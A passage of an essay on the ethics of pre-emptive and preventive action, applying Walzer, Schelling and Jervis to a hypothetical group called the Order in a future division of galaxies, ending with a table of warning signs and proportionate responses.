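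Owners should therefore treat a refusal to admit inspectors as evidence of danger if everyone had agreed to admit them. Without such an agreement, the Order might have an innocent reason for keeping strangers away from its defences.

Accusers can also be wrong or dishonest. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, saying it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. The Order's accusers should have to show their evidence to neutral judges.

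### Walzer on striking first

Refusing a share and going to war are both ways to act before a danger has fully developed. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer distinguishes *pre-emptive* war, which a state fights because it faces a serious threat of attack, from *preventive* war, which it fights to stop a rival from growing too strong.

A traditional rule, which the American statesman Daniel Webster stated in the 1840s, allows a first strike only when the need is so urgent that there is no time to think. Walzer finds this too strict. He would allow a first strike when an enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing it, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk. Boastful speeches are not enough, and neither is an ordinary arms build-up, unless it breaks a limit both sides accepted.

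Walzer's main example is the war of June 1967. Egypt had expelled United Nations peacekeepers, moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel struck first, and Walzer thinks it was justified, though he also thinks Egypt's leaders may not have planned to start a war. His standard spares a threatened state from having to wait, but it has a serious drawback, because it can permit an attack on an enemy who would not have attacked.

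People who defend preventive war argue that a balance of power protects everyone's freedom, and that fighting early kills fewer people than fighting late. Walzer answers that power is always shifting, so wars would never end if every shift justified one. He also objects to killing people who have not yet threatened anyone.

Walzer's conditions, together with the German test of potential, are a good basis for judging a shareholder. A shareholder becomes a genuine danger when public evidence shows all three of the following: it intends to rule or harm people outside its share, its preparations give it a real possibility of succeeding, and further waiting would deprive the others of their last good chance to respond. On the day of the division, the Order meets none of these conditions. Its creed is compatible with persuasion alone, and nobody has found any weapons.

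Milder responses need less proof. The neighbours could increase inspections because of a worrying speech, and suspend new deliveries of resources because of an unexplained shipyard. Only attacking the Order or taking away its share should require all three conditions.

### How caution can create the danger

Acting early can also produce the attack that people fear. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing.

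The Order and its neighbours could end up in the same position. Suppose peace is worth 100 to each side. Striking a side that is waiting is worth 60, being struck while waiting is worth 10, and if both strike, each gets 30. A side does better by waiting as long as it thinks the chance of being attacked is below two in three. If striking a waiting side is worth 90 instead of 60, that limit falls to one in three. Both sides prefer peace in both cases, but a smaller fear of attack is enough to start a war in the second.

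If the neighbours announced that they would act on a 6.25% suspicion, the Order would have good reason to fear them. It might build weapons to protect itself, which would look like preparation for conquest and raise the neighbours' suspicion further.

The threshold calculation can include this effect. Suppose that refusing the Order its shares would create a 3% chance that it attacks out of resentment or fear, and that this attack would be as damaging and as easy to stop as one made with its shares. Refusal is then worthwhile only if the Order's chance of attacking with its shares is above 9.25%, because each percentage point of risk that exclusion creates raises the threshold by one point. An Order without galaxies would probably do less damage, which would lower the threshold somewhat.

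In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that security dilemmas are worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. They almost disappear when both conditions are reversed. Fully settled galaxies would probably strongly favour defence. Defensive measures may also be easier to recognise there, since scattered habitats and interceptors are of little use in an invasion. Large lasers are harder to classify, because the same machine could push a settler's ship or burn a neighbour's planet.

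The period before settlement is more dangerous, because a first strike could be decisive and a colony ship may be mistaken for a weapon. Restrictions are most useful then, but they are also most likely to frighten people into fighting. Restricting every group at once, with inspectors from all sides, would frighten people less than restricting the Order alone.

### Signs to look for

The most useful signs of danger are those a peaceful group would have little reason to show. Beliefs are the weakest evidence. Preparations are usually stronger evidence when they break a rule the share's owner has accepted.

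| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | | |
| The creed says everyone should live under the group's rule | It hopes to persuade them | Argue with it |
| Leaders teach that outsiders deserve to die, or that promises to them don't count | They are posturing for followers | Watch more closely and rely less on promises |
| **Preparation** | | |
| The group moves its people away from planets | It fears an attack | Ask for an explanation and offer to let it inspect others |
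| It expels inspectors it had agreed to admit | It suspects them of spying | Send inspectors from a neutral group and suspend new resources |
| It secretly builds launchers or lasers far larger than its settlements need | It plans to send out settlers | Demand that it open them to inspection or dismantle them |
| It gives an AI permanent orders to conquer others | None that is convincing | Prevent the orders from taking effect, by force if nothing else works |
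| **Act** | | |
| It tells followers elsewhere to seize their governments | A local leader acted alone | Arrest those involved and demand that the group disown them |
| It threatens mass cruelty unless others obey | It may be bluffing | Refuse, and stop the cruelty if possible |
| It launches an unauthorised fleet towards another share | The ships may carry refugees | Order the fleet to stop, and intercept it if it continues |
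| It attacks | An accident or a rogue commander, if it halts at once | Defend the victims and disarm those responsible |

The Order could also reassure its neighbours by letting dissenters leave, punishing officers who plan a conquest, or building defences that would be useless in an attack. A group that meant to attack could do some of this too, but it would lose soldiers, secrecy or weapons it needed for the attack.
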